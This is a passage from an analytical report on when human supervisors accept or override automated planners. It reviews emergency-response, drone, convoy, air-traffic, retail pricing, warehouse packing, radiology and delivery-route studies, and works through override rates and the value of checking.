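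The approval step was not the only thing that changed between the trials, so more sessions would not have isolated its effect. The planner may also have been different. Fischer and colleagues describe a single planning method for both trials, but Ramchurn and colleagues state that the on-the-loop version replanned after each rejection, while the in-the-loop version used a newer method that prepares for rejections in advance. Their pilot studies tested both methods in the on-the-loop version, with nobody approving assignments. Players rejected plans eight times with the old method and never with the new one. With the new method, they also completed 80% of the tasks in 17 minutes, compared with 75% in 19 minutes with the old one. The drop from 11 rejections to one in the main trials could therefore have come from the planner alone.

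The phone app also now showed each assignment on the map instead of only as text, which Fischer and colleagues believe did a lot to reduce confusion about where to go and with whom. According to Ramchurn and colleagues, the new app also displayed the task's deadline and asked "are you sure?" when someone tried to reject it, to discourage rejections. A lower rejection rate is therefore partly a result of the app making rejection harder.

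The timing of assignments may have mattered most. In the on-the-loop trial, 18 of the 51 assignments interrupted a task. Responders followed 26 of the other 33 (79%), about the same as the 77% they accepted in the in-the-loop trial. Following an assignment is different from pressing "accept", so the match is only suggestive. A planner that never interrupted people might have achieved much of the improvement without a commander to approve its plans. But it would not have handled a case like that of CE and KH, where the planner had no information that there was anything to interrupt.

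Fischer and colleagues warn that changes to the interface and differences between the players may confound the comparison. They present the statistics as a supplement to their analysis of the video, and ask readers not to overgeneralise. They are less careful in their discussion, where they state that the evaluation has shown that a human in the loop leads to a better completion rate. The evidence supports a narrower claim, that headquarters could now change the plan when it wanted to, and that its changes sometimes helped and sometimes did harm.

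### Editing a planner's allocations in HAC-ER

The approval screen became part of HAC-ER (Human-Agent Collectives for Emergency Response), a prototype system in which software located likely emergencies from public reports, drones checked them, and a planner allocated responders. Ramchurn, Huynh and colleagues (2015) write in *HAC-ER* that responders are more likely to accept plans a commander has vetted first. The figures in the longer 2016 paper come from the same AtomicOrchid sessions, so they don't confirm the result independently.

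*A Study of Human-Agent Collaboration for Multi-UAV Task Allocation in Dynamic Environments*, by Ramchurn, Fischer and colleagues, reports a test of the drone part of the system. Twenty pairs of volunteers searched for targets with six simulated drones, in runs of up to ten minutes. One member of each pair watched the camera feeds and the other allocated tasks. Each pair worked both with and without a planner, and in half the runs three drones dropped out unexpectedly.

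The planner used an algorithm called max-sum, in which drones and tasks exchange messages about how much each possible allocation would benefit the group, given travel time, priority and the drones' equipment. Suppose it sends drone A to task X, B to Y and C to Z. If the operator moves A to Y, the software deletes A's links to every other task, and max-sum rearranges the other drones around that choice. The planner keeps the override fixed while it plans the rest, much as it worked with the "keep" box in AtomicOrchid.

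Operators without a planner allocated drones by hand about 27 times per run when no drones dropped out and 25 times when some did. With the planner, they still did so about six and five times, respectively. This drop of roughly 80% is close to the drop in the commander's allocation messages when AtomicOrchid first got a planner. The study doesn't report how many allocations the planner proposed, so the override rate is unknown, but the operators changed something about once every two minutes. One said of the planner, "it's right most of the time but it's not perfect."

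Some of these edits led to others. When an operator replaced one drone with another, max-sum rearranged the rest, and the operator sometimes disliked the new arrangement and changed that by hand too. A single disagreement could therefore produce two or three edits. Other operators made changes as a precaution, sending two drones to an important area in case one dropped out.

The planner saved the operators mouse clicks, but the pairs found no more targets with it. When drones dropped out, the pairs completed an average of 5.9 tasks with the planner and 2.6 without, which narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). On a standard questionnaire, operators rated their workload higher with the planner when no drones dropped out (35.2 against 28.9), but slightly lower with it when some did (29.9 against 31.0). One participant described watching each new allocation "from the corner of my eye, just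 to make sure". This monitoring may have been extra work when a handmade plan would have needed no changes, but worth the effort when the plan had to change anyway.

An approved plan can become wrong when the information behind it changes, so HAC-ER recorded which reports and decisions each approved plan depended on. If an operator labelled a target as damaged infrastructure and later corrected the label to a water source, the software found the plans based on the old label and alerted the commander who had approved them. In tests, the alert arrived within a minute of the correction. The commander could then reconsider the approval without having to keep checking it.

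Professional responders tried parts of the system, but neither the HAC-ER papers nor the 2014 poster by Jiang and colleagues, which mentions field trials with Rescue Global, reports how often they changed a plan. The papers do report findings from workshops and focus groups. Working with Rescue Global and other emergency organisations, Ramchurn and colleagues found that the main challenge with the drone planner was making its plans understandable and adjustable, and that experts applied their own working rules to the system, such as putting casualties before everything else. In the AtomicOrchid trials, the people at headquarters were university researchers with about half an hour's training on the screens. The override rates from these trials may be lower than professionals would produce, because a professional who always puts casualties first would override any plan that sent the nearest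 medic elsewhere, however well it scored.

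## Do operators reject the bad plans and accept the good ones?

Operators mostly reject bad plans and accept good ones, but they let many bad plans through. In the experiment with the most complete counts, people caught between 46% and 81% of a planner's bad recommendations, depending on how the planner explained them, and wrongly rejected between 6% and 9% of the good ones. People this accurate would improve the results of a planner that is wrong one time in three, but could easily worsen the results if it is wrong only one time in thirty.

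We can't tell from the AtomicOrchid trials whether operators reject bad plans and accept good ones, because nobody knew which of the planner's assignments were good. In a simulator, researchers can mix bad plans in with good ones, or compare operators with a baseline that accepts every plan.

### Four outcomes

A plan can be good or bad, and the supervisor can accept or reject it:

| | Supervisor accepts | Supervisor rejects |
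|---|---|---|
| **Good plan** | Proper use | Wrong rejection |
| **Bad plan** | Wrong acceptance | Correct rejection |

An override rate counts rejections of bad plans and rejections of good plans together. Suppose 10 of a planner's 100 plans are bad, and the operator rejects 10 plans. The override rate is 10% whether the operator rejected all the bad plans or accepted them all and rejected 10 good ones.

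### What a check is worth

Rejecting a bad plan avoids a loss, rejecting a good one causes a loss, and checking takes time. The average value of checking a plan is therefore:

(share of bad plans × share caught × loss avoided) − (share of good plans × share wrongly rejected × loss caused) − cost of checking

Suppose Ruth catches 70% of bad plans and wrongly rejects 5% of good ones. Each bad plan she catches saves the team 60 minutes, each good plan she rejects costs it 20 minutes, and each check takes one minute. With the same skill, she helps a planner that is right 90% of the time and harms one that is right 97% of the time:

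| Minutes per plan | 90% reliable | 97% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching bad plans | 0.10 × 0.70 × 60 = 4.20 | 0.03 × 0.70 × 60 = 1.26 |
| Lost by rejecting good plans | 0.90 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.90 | 0.97 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.97 |
| Spent on checking | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Net value of a check** | **+2.30** | **−0.71** |

Over 100 plans, Ruth saves the team 230 minutes with the first planner and loses the team 71 minutes with the second. She breaks even when reliability is about 95%.

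Ruth's log would also look worse with the better planner. With the first planner, she rejects about 11.5 plans in 100, and 61% of those rejections are correct. With the second, she rejects about 7, and only 30% are correct. Someone reading the second log might conclude that Ruth has poor judgement, although only the number of bad plans has changed.

Checking a reliable planner can still be worthwhile. If a bad plan loses 200 minutes instead of 60, checking the 97% planner is worth 2.23 minutes per plan. Ruth can also choose which plans to check. Suppose a third of the plans involve flooded roads, and all of the planner's mistakes are among them. Then 9% of those plans are bad, and checking only those is worth 1.87 minutes each, even if a bad plan loses only 60 minutes.

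Two of the assumptions probably make Ruth look more effective than she would be. One is that her skill stays fixed, although people tend to pay less attention as mistakes become rarer. The other is that she has a better plan to replace a bad one, which matters because rejecting a plan doesn't help if the replacement is just as bad.

### What an explanation changes

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), 60 volunteers guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a city. In each of three half-hour missions, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested six route changes, four good and two bad. The volunteers could recognise the bad ones from their commander's text messages, which confirmed or ruled out activity along the planned route.

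The researchers divided the volunteers into three groups of 20. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw the reason for it, and the last saw the reason plus the age of the information behind it (for example, one hour or six hours). Over the three missions, each volunteer received 12 good recommendations and 6 bad ones:

| Explanation | Bad ones caught | Good ones wrongly rejected | Override rate |
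|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.75 of 6 (46%) | 0.85 of 12 (7%) | 20% |
| Reason | 4.86 of 6 (81%) | 1.10 of 12 (9%) | 33% |
| Reason and age of information | 3.35 of 6 (56%) | 0.75 of 12 (6%) | 23% |

The group that saw only the reason caught significantly more bad recommendations than either of the other groups. The differences in how many good recommendations the groups rejected were small enough to be chance. This suggests that the reason helped people tell good recommendations from bad ones. If it had only made them more suspicious, they should have rejected many more good recommendations too.

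Nearly one in five overrides rejected a good recommendation, and volunteers accepted about one bad recommendation each on average. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the 33% override rate matched the share of recommendations that were bad. Individual results varied widely. Eight volunteers accepted all six bad recommendations, while 17 accepted none. Six of the eight were in the group without explanations.

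Wright and colleagues argue that the age of the information made things worse because it was ambiguous, and ambiguity encourages people to go along with the agent. An enemy reported six hours earlier might have left or might still be there. The commander's messages could settle this, but only for volunteers who had read and remembered them. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds, while the volunteers were also watching camera feeds for hostile targets and answering questions. Time pressure at the moment of decision is a less likely cause of the misses, since the simulation paused once a volunteer acknowledged a suggestion.

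The group that judged best trusted the agent least. On a trust scale from 12 to 84, it averaged 54, compared with 59 for the group without explanations and 62 for the group that also saw the information's age. Only the difference between 54 and 62 was statistically significant. Low trust may be appropriate for an agent that is wrong a third of the time. A designer who chose the display with the highest trust score would have picked one that led to worse judgments.

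In a second experiment, Wright and colleagues also gave volunteers information about the alternative route. The agent's explanations then made little difference to how often people accepted bad advice. That makes sense if an explanation mainly tells supervisors what they don't already know, because someone who can see both routes needs it less.

### Which mistake is worse?

Wright and colleagues counted each kind of mistake as one point and described accepting bad advice as complacent. But the two mistakes had different consequences for the convoy. The agent always recommended leaving the planned route, and the researchers had told the volunteers that the alternative was at least as safe. So accepting a bad recommendation apparently meant an unnecessary detour, while rejecting a good one meant driving on into possible danger.

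Compared with accepting everything, the best group avoided 4.86 unnecessary detours per person but drove into danger 1.10 times. If driving into danger is more than about 4.4 times as bad as a detour, as it surely is in a real convoy, always accepting would have been better. A volunteer who hadn't kept up with the commander's messages could therefore have had a good reason to accept, and we can't tell this apart from complacency using the counts.

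Even if accepting a bad plan and rejecting a good one are equally bad, and checking takes no time or effort, supervisors as skilled as the best group would leave the number of mistakes unchanged with a planner that was right about 90% of the time. A planner that was right 97% of the time would make 3 mistakes in 100 on its own and about 9 with their supervision. This is only an illustration, because supervisors would probably learn to reject fewer plans from such a reliable planner.

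Other studies are more favorable to explanations. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), operators directed a mixed team of unmanned vehicles while an agent proposed a first-choice and a second-choice plan for each mission. When the agent showed more of its reasoning and predictions, the operators chose better and trusted it more, without taking longer or reporting a higher workload. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) also reports that the benefits can come without extra workload, although showing uncertainty didn't raise trust further.

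The results may differ from those of the convoy experiment because the tasks differed. Mercado's operators compared two complete plans, so information about each plan's likely results was directly relevant to their choice. The convoy volunteers saw one suggestion, and even with the extra information they had to work out whether an old report was still accurate. Both cases count as "more transparency", so the term is too vague to predict whether a display will help.

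### Plans from language models

A language model can write a fluent plan that breaks the rules of the task. *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) compares a language model with a classical solver, which either gives the shortest correct plan or reports that no solution exists. People's trust depended mainly on whether the plans were correct. Explanations helped people judge the correctness of the language model's plans but had little effect on trust. Letting people ask the model to refine a plan showed some promise for raising trust but did not significantly improve how well they judged the plans.

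The explanations in that study were unusually helpful. For a correct plan, participants read that it met the goal conditions, and for an incorrect one, they read which rule it broke or which goal it missed. This left them little to judge. Outside an experiment, software that could reliably make such judgments could also discard the bad plans itself. The convoy agent's reasons were a harder test because the volunteers had to combine them with something else they knew.

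In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used a language-model agent for everyday tasks such as booking flights and making card payments. They could add steps to its plan, rewrite them or split them before the agent carried them out. The agent worked well when the plan was good and users were suitably involved in carrying it out, but people easily trusted bad plans that looked plausible, so being able to edit a plan did not guarantee that they would notice its faults.

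Neither study is close enough to the vehicle experiments to count as a replication, but they suggest that the same problem occurs with language models. It may be harder to solve there, because an operator may be able to see on a map that a bad route crosses a danger zone, whereas a well-written list gives no visible sign that a step is missing.

### When the planner keeps asking

The convoy volunteers had to respond to every suggestion, but operators in a series of experiments at MIT could ignore the planner's requests for attention. One operator supervised several unmanned vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones. The operator approved a list of tasks, which the vehicles divided among themselves.

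When the planner scored a new schedule above the current one, a button turned green and a sound played. Pressing the button opened a screen for comparing the two schedules, where the operator could accept the new one, reject it or try to modify it. Until the operator approved a change, the vehicles followed the last approved list.

*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) tested prompting operators every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Rapid replanning could overload the operators and worsen the results. *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Maere and Cummings, 2012) later reported that at least a third of these operators had ignored the prompts. Those who worked with the prompts performed significantly better and had a lower workload.

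An operator who ignores a prompt has skipped a check and never finds out whether the new schedule was any good, which is different from rejecting a plan. Cummings and colleagues describe operators who ignored the requests and imposed rapid replans of their own. These operators took more control over the timing of the plans but got worse results, because the replans added to their work and kept the vehicles from performing at full capacity.

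The operators who ignored the prompts might not have done better by obeying them. Operators chose for themselves whether to obey, and someone who was struggling with the simulation might both ignore prompts and score badly. People with video-game experience tended to cooperate more with the planner and performed better, and their practice with busy screens could partly explain both.

In the follow-up, 29 operators had a dial to set the prompting interval or turn the prompts off. Each completed three 15-minute missions, with the interval initially set to 30, 45 or 120 seconds, in varying order. They used the dial in 54 of the 87 missions, but tended to stay near the initial interval. They found the fewest targets and tracked targets least well when the interval started at 30 seconds.

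The starting interval made no significant difference to how often operators opened a new plan or to the share of time they were busy, so extra replanning is unlikely to explain the poorer results. The alerts may have been distracting, since hearing an alert and deciding to leave it takes attention but isn't logged as work. The effect of replanning also depends on which result is measured. Maere, Clare and Cummings, in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, found that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking.

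In a busier version of the simulation, 31 operators worked with prompts every 30 and every 45 seconds. Clare (2013), in *Modeling Real-Time Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Unmanned Vehicles*, reports that the faster prompts kept them more than 70% occupied for almost the entire mission but did not improve performance. In terms of the formula, more frequent prompts multiply the work of checking, but the benefit doesn't grow in proportion because a plan made 30 seconds after the last one often has little new in it.

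### What operators added by not simply obeying

Following the prompts helped, but accepting everything was not the best policy. Clare compared 48 operators, who flew two 20-minute missions each, with a reference mission by an "obedient human" who always accepted the planner's proposals. The obedient human searched 56.2% of the area. The operators averaged 63.0%, a relative improvement of 12%, and the best reached 85.0%.

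Supervision helped on average: in 80 of the 96 missions, operators covered more ground than they would have by agreeing to everything, and in the other 16 they covered less.

Much of the improvement probably came from adding to the plan rather than rejecting it. Operators could create new search tasks to direct where the planner looked next, then request a schedule that included them. In earlier data from the same simulation, the best performers intervened more often and were less satisfied with the planner. The table of four outcomes leaves out this kind of contribution. An operator who accepts every schedule but keeps adding search tasks in promising places has an override rate of zero and may be doing an excellent job.

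### Does distrust make people better judges?

Clare also tested whether the same 48 operators' initial trust mattered. Before the missions, Clare gave one group positive comments about the planner, another group negative comments, and a third group none. The positive group began with 21% more trust than the negative group. The negative comments had no significant effect compared with no comments, and by the end of the experiment the three groups' trust no longer differed significantly.

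The groups covered about the same area, so making operators more wary did not improve their main result. Operators who had heard negative comments accounted for 11 of the 14 missions in which someone destroyed a friendly target or broke the rules for attacking hostile ones. They were also 61% and 46% slower than the positive group to answer a message at two points in the mission.

Clare favors the explanation that the wary operators had less spare mental capacity and missed or misunderstood instructions. If so, distrust of the planner harmed a part of the job that the planner didn't do, since the operator made the decision to fire. The evidence is thin, because each operator flew two missions and as few as six people could account for all 11 mistakes.

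Lower trust had the opposite effect on frequent video-game players. Those who had heard negative comments performed 10% better than those who had heard positive ones. Clare argues that gamers tend to trust automation too much, so lowering their trust brought it closer to the level the planner's performance justified. This seems to conflict with the 2010 finding that gamers did better because they cooperated with the planner. Both can be true if operators do better when they look at new plans as prompted but don't assume that the plans are good. Telling all operators to be more sceptical would help some of them and distract others.

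### Disagreement over method

A supervisor may also reject a good plan because they would have done the job differently. Air traffic control is a good place to study this because there are often several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart. A controller can turn either aircraft or change its altitude, and controllers have their own habits in choosing between these.

A European research project called MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept a machine's advice more readily if it matched what they would have done themselves. The project's term for this match was "strategic conformance", according to an article in Leonardo Times, an aerospace magazine from Delft. In a test reported by Hilburn, Westin and Borst (2015) in *Will Controllers Accept a Machine That Thinks Like They Think?*, controllers first resolved simulated conflicts on their own. Later they were shown the same conflicts,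 disguised, with advice presented as a machine's. The advice was either the controller's own earlier solution or a colleague's different one.

Controllers accepted their own solutions more often than their colleagues'. Disagreement over method can explain the difference, but a general distrust of machines can't, because the controllers believed that all the advice came from a machine. We can learn little about the quality of the advice from these rejections, since the colleagues' solutions worked too.

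But controllers also rejected some of their own solutions. They had already shown that they approved of the method, so they may have distrusted the machine that appeared to suggest it, or they may just be inconsistent. Suppose a controller who faces the same conflict twice, without advice, chooses the same solution only 75% of the time. If the same controller then rejects 25% of their own solutions when a machine appears to suggest them, inconsistency would account for all the rejections. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to measure how often controllers repeat their own choices without advice, or present the same advice as coming from a trusted colleague.

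In the formula, rejecting a safe solution in favour of another safe one loses little except time. A planner that imitates its supervisor would prevent many of these harmless overrides, but it would also tend to copy the supervisor's mistakes, which are the ones the supervisor is least likely to catch. The supervisor could therefore accept more plans overall while rejecting fewer of the bad ones.

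Another approach is to let operators change the planner's priorities. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues let operators of the MIT vehicles do this, for instance by ranking tracking known targets above searching for new ones. This improved the operators' awareness of the situation but made no significant difference to mission performance. It also makes a disagreement easier to interpret, because a change in priorities shows what the operator thought was wrong with the plan, while a rejection alone does not.

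## Do overrides improve results in real operations?

In most workplaces that researchers have studied, overrides made the measured result worse on average. Merchants at a car-parts retailer reduced profitability by 5.77% when they overruled a decision tool, and radiologists who took scans out of queue order read them more slowly. But supermarket managers appear to have improved on an automated ordering system. At Zalando, a European fashion retailer, half of the managers' price changes raised profits, and the company's own forecasts were mostly enough to identify which ones.

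These people work under a planner every day, whereas the AtomicOrchid commanders did so for half an hour. The merchants and shop managers resemble Ruth because they answer for decisions that software proposes. The packers, radiologists and delivery couriers are more like her responders, because they get their next task from software and sometimes do something else.

In Alibaba's warehouses, for example, software tells packers which items to put in which box, and in what order, to leave as little empty space as possible. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription*, found that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, typically by taking a larger box. They report that the departures increased packing time and that larger boxes use more material. A simple comparison of packing times couldn't have shown that the departures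 caused the delay, because packers may switch boxes when a package is awkward and would have taken longer anyway.

### People override unusual cases

Suppose Ruth's planner issues 100 assignments. Eighty are easy and take 30 minutes each, and 20 are hard and take 90 minutes each. Ruth overrides ten of the hard ones, which then take 75 minutes each, so every override saves 15 minutes. But in the log, the assignments she changed average 75 minutes and those she left alone average about 37. Someone who compared only these averages would wrongly conclude that her overrides double the time an assignment takes.

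An analyst who knew which assignments were hard could compare 75 minutes with 90. Records let analysts adjust for some sources of difficulty, such as distance or package size. But people often override the planner because of something nobody recorded, which is also why the planner didn't account for it.

An experiment avoids this by randomly choosing the days on which Ruth is allowed to override the planner. With the same mix of jobs, 100 assignments take 4,050 minutes when she is allowed to intervene and 4,200 when she isn't. Her ten overrides therefore save 150 minutes, or 15 each, which is the correct figure. The comparison includes the assignments she never touched, so her choosing the hard ones doesn't bias it. However, the estimate is reliable only if the permission has no other effect. For example, if Ruth stopped watching on days when she couldn't intervene, she might also send fewer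 useful warnings.

### Forbidding overrides at random

A retailer of replacement car parts tested whether to let its merchants override a data-driven tool in decisions such as which parts to stop stocking. Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, report that the merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. The overrides raised profitability for parts whose sales were still growing, but lowered it for parts whose sales were mature or in decline.

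A likely reason is that a new part has little sales history. A merchant who knows how many cars of a new model are on the road may predict demand better than a tool with a few months of data. The tool has much more data for a part that has sold for fifteen years. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at another large retailer, describes a similar pattern in forecasting. Managers improved on the model when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain, but could make forecasts worse when stakeholders pressured them or their incentives were misaligned. The car-parts retailer could therefore do better by allowing overrides only for newer parts than by allowing or forbidding them all.

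Zalando's experiments show in the most detail which overrides help. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes software that forecasts each product's demand in each country at 15 discount levels, then chooses discounts between 0% and 70% to maximise profit, subject to a revenue target. Category managers, who specialise in one part of the range such as men's outdoor sportswear, can override the result. An override can only lower a price, and it sets the same discount for a product in every country. Managers changed about 7% of daily prices during the study.

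Other managers have to approve these changes, but they do so in batches that can contain thousands of products, and they consider only whether the overall level of discount suits the country. Although this arrangement is in-the-loop, nobody reviews the individual decisions.

In both experiments, category managers proposed changes as usual, and the company blocked those changes for randomly chosen groups of similar products. (It randomised groups because a cheaper boot can take sales from the boot next to it.) The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered only the half of the overrides that the company expected to do worst. The second lasted 13 days and covered the whole range. The table gives the effect of blocking on products for which managers had made a change:

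| Result of blocking overrides | Overrides expected to do worst | All overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Price | +30% | +14% |
| Units sold | −65% | −39% |
| Revenue | −60% | −38% |
| Profit | +237% | No significant change |

The 237% gain looks large partly because even a modest gain is a large percentage of a small profit. Under the managers' prices, half the products made a profit and the other half made a loss, so their combined profit was probably close to zero.

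In the second experiment, blocking overrides with better forecasts reduced profit. Blocking those with worse forecasts seemed to raise it, as in the first experiment, but this time the difference could have been due to chance. Two weeks is also a short time to judge price cuts. If clothes don't sell at the higher price, Zalando may have to discount them more heavily at the end of the season, so the experiments may make blocking look better than it is.

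A raw comparison would have made these overrides look better than they were. The overridden prices were 7% of all prices but brought in 15% of revenue, or about 2.3 times as much per price as the untouched ones. If blocking overrides cuts revenue by 38%, the overrides had raised it by a factor of only roughly 1.6. The rest of the gap presumably exists because managers chose products that were already selling well. Ruth's overrides, by contrast, looked harmful because she picked hard cases.

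Huelden and colleagues rated each override by using the company's own forecasts to compare the profit margin at the manager's price with the margin at the software's price. The manager's price sometimes had the higher forecast margin, they explain, because the software has to respect safety limits, such as a maximum price change from one week to the next, and managers don't. In some of the best overrides, the manager may therefore have used no information that the software lacked, and only taken responsibility for a price change that the company wouldn't let the software make alone.

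### When nobody can block the override

Hospitals can hardly forbid randomly chosen doctors to use their judgement, but researchers can sometimes use random assignment that already exists. Ibanez, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Discretionary Task Ordering*, studied 2.4 million readings by radiologists. The planner was a simple queue, and doctors were supposed to take the first scan in it. They often chose instead a scan that resembled the one they had just read, or one they expected to finish quickly.

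Cases reached the doctors' queues at random, so chance decided whether a doctor had a tempting case further down the queue. Ibanez and colleagues used this chance variation, which statisticians call an instrumental variable, in place of an experiment. Doctors with a tempting case will leave the queue's order more often than those without one, and any resulting difference in speed can't be due to their being slower or having harder patients. The method requires that the temptation affect reading speed only through the doctor's decision to leave the order.

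Health Imaging, a trade outlet, reports estimates that departing from the assigned order increased reading times by 13%, and that without these departures the practice could have saved 2,494 hours a year and increased its annual profit by 3%.

In one model in Ibanez and colleagues' online appendix, inexperienced doctors spent about 8% more time on a scan they took out of order than on a comparable scan taken in order. The increase was about 14% when they jumped to the scan likely to be quickest, and about 5% when they looked for a scan like the previous one. When two similar scans happened to come up in a row in the queue, the second took about 1% less time than usual. Repetition saves a little time, but finding the next similar scan takes more time than the repetition saves.

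Doctors deviated from the order more often as they gained experience. They also got better at it, though very slowly. By the appendix's estimates, a radiologist would have to read more than 200,000 scans before the basic 8% penalty disappeared.

The doctors may still have been right to leave the queue, because speed is only one of the things that matter. A slower reading could be more careful, and a scan further down the queue may be more urgent. Speed can also be a bad target. ITN, another trade outlet, describes research on 2.1 million scans that 115 radiologists read for 62 hospitals. Quiroga, one of the researchers, warns that a strong focus on relative value units, a standard measure of medical output, may worsen service to hospitals and patients.

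### Information, habit and convenience

Sun and colleagues divide the packers' departures into two kinds. In an information deviation, the packer has information that the software lacks and finds a better solution. The software might treat a winter coat as a rigid block, while the packer can see that it will fold. In a complexity deviation, the plan would work, but the packer is unwilling or unable to follow it exactly. The items might fit the smaller box in only one arrangement, for example, and the packer would rather not search for it.

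The distinction is useful but not always clear-cut, as supermarket ordering shows. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar and colleagues, 2010) examined 19,417 item-store combinations across five supermarkets in one chain. Software proposed what to order and when, and store managers could change its proposals. Managers consistently moved orders from the busiest days to quieter ones.

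The software did not account for the cost of staff time or the extra sales that come from better-stocked shelves. The managers' changes depended on how much shelf space each product had and how many units came in a case compared with daily demand, as one would expect if they were weighing these factors. Van Donselaar and colleagues conclude that the managers seem to have improved on the system, though they inferred this from patterns in the orders, not from an experiment. The managers may have made some changes for convenience, to avoid having staff unpack crates on a busy Saturday, but such an override can still be a good one if it avoids a cost the planner should have counted.

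Other shop managers did less well. *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), a field experiment, found that store managers repeatedly delayed orders the system recommended and rushed to order when it recommended none, and it treats behavioural bias as the likely cause. Özdemir and Tenhiälä, in *Online Supplement to Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment*, discuss managers who reduce automated orders and a problem called censorship bias. Sales records show what customers bought, but not what they would have bought if the shelf hadn't been empty. If a shop has six jars and ten people want one, the manager sees only six sales and may cut the next order to six. The shop then runs out again, and six seems to have been the right number.

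Overrides by delivery couriers are harder to judge. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, analysed about 54,000 routes in Shanghai. They trained a model to predict travel times and used it to compute the fastest way to visit each courier's remaining stops. The courier's next stop was the first one on that route in 47% of cases. The other 53% aren't necessarily overrides, because the researchers computed the routes afterwards and don't know what navigation aids the couriers had.

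The couriers' agreement with the best route fell from 65% with two parcels left to below 30% with 14 or more. Relative to chance, however, they followed the route more closely when they had more to deliver, since someone choosing at random would agree 50% of the time with two parcels left and only 7% of the time with 14.

Distance influenced couriers' choices most. They were 1.65 times as likely to choose a stop if it was next on the best route, other things being equal, but typically preferred another stop once the recommended one was 37% further away in both distance and time. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul interpret this as a taste for quick wins. The couriers' routes had a median predicted travel time 54% above the optimum, and inexperienced couriers lost more by leaving the best route.

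The 54% is probably too high. The route-finding program looks for the lowest predicted times, so it tends to select journeys whose times the model has underestimated, and the "best" route would take longer than predicted. The model explained only about 60% of the variation in speeds (on a logarithmic scale) for journeys it hadn't seen. The comparison also ignores reasons a courier might have for a detour, such as an office that opens at ten. Still, journeys took a median of 51% longer than the model predicted, so there is no sign that the couriers knew the traffic better than the model did.

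An older figure for departures from planned delivery routes is higher, but one decision can produce many departures from a fixed sequence. Li and Phillips (2018) studied a large soft-drink company's deliveries in Mexico and the United States, where crews had a planned sequence of stops. According to Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul, 75% of those deliveries did not follow the prescribed order. If a driver with ten stops visits the last one first and then follows the plan, all ten deliveries are out of position. A method that recomputes the route after every stop, as in Shanghai, might count only one departure.

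Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul also describe a 2021 field experiment by Kawaguchi with workers who chose products for vending machines. The workers often ignored the software's recommendations, and this did not measurably worsen their results. They followed the recommendations more often when the software took their own beliefs into account.

### Improving the planner

A company that records the planner's proposals, what people did instead and the circumstances can train a second model to predict overrides. How it should use the predictions depends on whether the overrides improve results.

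Sun and colleagues used packers' overrides to change the software's plans. Their model identified packages that packers were likely to move to a larger box, and the software adjusted its instructions for those packages in advance. Alibaba then randomly assigned orders to the new or old software. Among the targeted packages, the share that packers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%.

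The override rate fell here because the planner adjusted its proposals to suit the packers, not because the packers became more obedient or trusting. But packers would have used the original box for about 70% of the targeted packages. If the new software proposed larger boxes for some of these, it used more cardboard than necessary. Whether a 4.5% gain in speed is worth that depends on the cost of labour and boxes.

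The supermarket study by van Donselaar and colleagues also replaced the managers' adjustments with a rule learned from them. The rule spread the work of handling deliveries more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock. A rule can outperform the people it imitates because it applies their usual judgement every time, while people are inconsistent, like the air traffic controllers who rejected their own earlier solutions.

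In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions*, Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer (2023) modelled each salesperson's past pricing at a company that sells aluminium to other businesses, then showed salespeople the price from their own model while they worked. Profits rose, although the model lacked the salesperson's private knowledge of the customer. The gain came from reducing inconsistency in each salesperson's pricing over time.

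But a route planner that learned from every courier in Shanghai would also learn their habit of preferring the nearest stop. Amazon and DHL are both trying to build drivers' behaviour into their routes. Proposals for Amazon's public routing challenge included learning from the most effective drivers' routes, or extracting constraints from the data for a conventional route-finder to use. Both approaches are meant to keep the drivers' local knowledge without their habits. At Zalando, imitating the weaker overrides would have been wrong, and Huelden and colleagues propose blocking those while allowing the stronger ones.

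Overrides also change the data a planner learns from. CRA's *Human-in-the-loop dynamic pricing* (2026), a consultancy's summary of research by Maxime Cohen and colleagues, gives an example from pricing. Suppose a manager hears that a celebrity has worn a jacket and cuts its price to sell as many as possible while the interest lasts. Sales triple, and the software, which has no data about the celebrity, attributes the whole increase to the discount and starts recommending discounts for similar jackets. If the manager recorded a reason for the change, the company could exclude that week from the training data. It could also leave a few randomly chosen overrides unapplied, as Zalando did, to learn what would have happened without them.

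### Building a plan in pieces

The people who planned the work of NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers mostly avoided asking their automated planner for a finished plan, which makes overrides harder to count. Two rovers, Spirit and Opportunity, landed in January 2004, and staff on Earth had to write a new plan for each rover every Martian day. Scientists deliberately requested more observations than a rover's resources allowed. An operator then used the planner, MAPGEN, to decide which requests would fit and when, within the rover's energy limits and safety rules.

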